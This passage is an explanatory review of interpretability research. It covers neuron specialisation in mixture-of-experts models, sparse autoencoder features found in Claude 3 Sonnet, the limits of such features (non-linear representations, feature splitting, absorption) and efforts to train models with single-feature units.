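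Neurons in mixture-of-experts models specialise to some extent. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the neurons most important for particular domains. The sets from different samples of the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, while sets for different domains overlapped by 15–24%. A domain is much broader than a feature, so a neuron that matters in only one domain could still be polysemantic. The team also removed the least important quarter of the neurons from six models and preserved 91–98% of their average performance, which is further evidence that large models can lose individual neurons without much damage.

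### Single-feature directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

The evidence for single-feature directions in large models comes mainly from dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied it to a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the activations between layers in the middle of the model.

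Many latents had a recognisable meaning across languages, and some responded to images as well as text. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers held it at ten times its usual maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, so the latent affected behaviour as well as matching a pattern in the text. Of the latents examined, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers. Large models can therefore have directions that represent a single feature fairly cleanly, even when no individual neuron matches them closely.

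The reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, so only about 12 million latents were in use. That SAE had features for about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. The team expected an SAE to need many more latents to cover rare concepts. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 also left a lot unexplained.

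### What the extracted features are

An SAE is designed to describe activations as sums of directions, whether or not the model itself works this way. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts correspond to directions, from a strong one, that directions are the best description of all concepts. Successful probes and experiments like the one with the bridge support the weak claim. Barez and colleagues doubt the strong claim because some representations are not linear.

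In a well-known example, Engels and others (2025) found that several language models represent the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and moving forward by a day corresponds to a seventh of a turn. An SAE could give each day its own latent, and all seven might look monosemantic, but none of them would show the order of the days, which a model needs to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

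A feature may also be made up of simpler features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions found by the first. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist" and "Germany". One could call the original latent a single feature or a combination of several, as with the neuron for hockey and Canada.

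The splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw with base64 can be more or less useful. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for "bank" that might split usefully into latents for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into latents that detect particular words regardless of meaning. In a related problem called absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not fire on "short" because another latent represents that word. The general latent looks monosemantic because it never fires on a wrong word, but the feature can be present even when the latent doesn't fire.

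The penalty on active latents can lead a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to combine features that the model represents separately. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is an adjective" as (0, 1), so a word with both properties has the activations (1, 1). An SAE can reconstruct these activations equally well with two latents or with one latent that points along (1, 1). The penalty favours the single latent because it is sparser.

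According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Other methods, which make different assumptions about the features, have matched SAEs on some tests. If two equally good sets of features differ, neither can be a complete list of the units the model uses.

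Some latents are not monosemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* describes a latent from a GPT-2 SAE that was automatically labelled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fired on 47.5% of the inputs tested and responded to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". This is an extreme case in a small model, but it shows why the number of latents can't be taken as the number of single features.

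### Training large models for single-feature units

No developer is known to have trained a frontier model for single-feature units, so nobody has measured how this would affect performance at that scale. One of the largest attempts to change neurons during training was the 64-layer SoLU model, whose interpretability improved less than that of the smaller SoLU models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, treats it as unsettled whether developers should encourage or inhibit monosemanticity.

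Even the descriptive evidence lags behind current models. Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are several generations old. Most of the neuron studies from 2026 use open-weight models because outsiders can't inspect the neurons of closed ones, and the largest open-weight models need more memory and compute than some researchers have. Herbst and colleagues left out DeepSeek-V3 for this reason, though they expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is similarly sparse.

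Another approach, which takes less compute, is to change an existing model. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tune a language model together with an SAE, so that the model has to work with sums of a few SAE directions. In a 2026 version by Miller and others, the training also pushes the directions towards being perpendicular, which reduces interference and makes it easier to recover a unique set of features. Unlike training an ordinary SAE, this method changes the representation that the model uses. It produces cleaner directions but does not give each feature its own neuron. Barez and colleagues report that the approach largely preserves performance on the tasks tested, but these results do not show how such a model would handle unfamiliar inputs.
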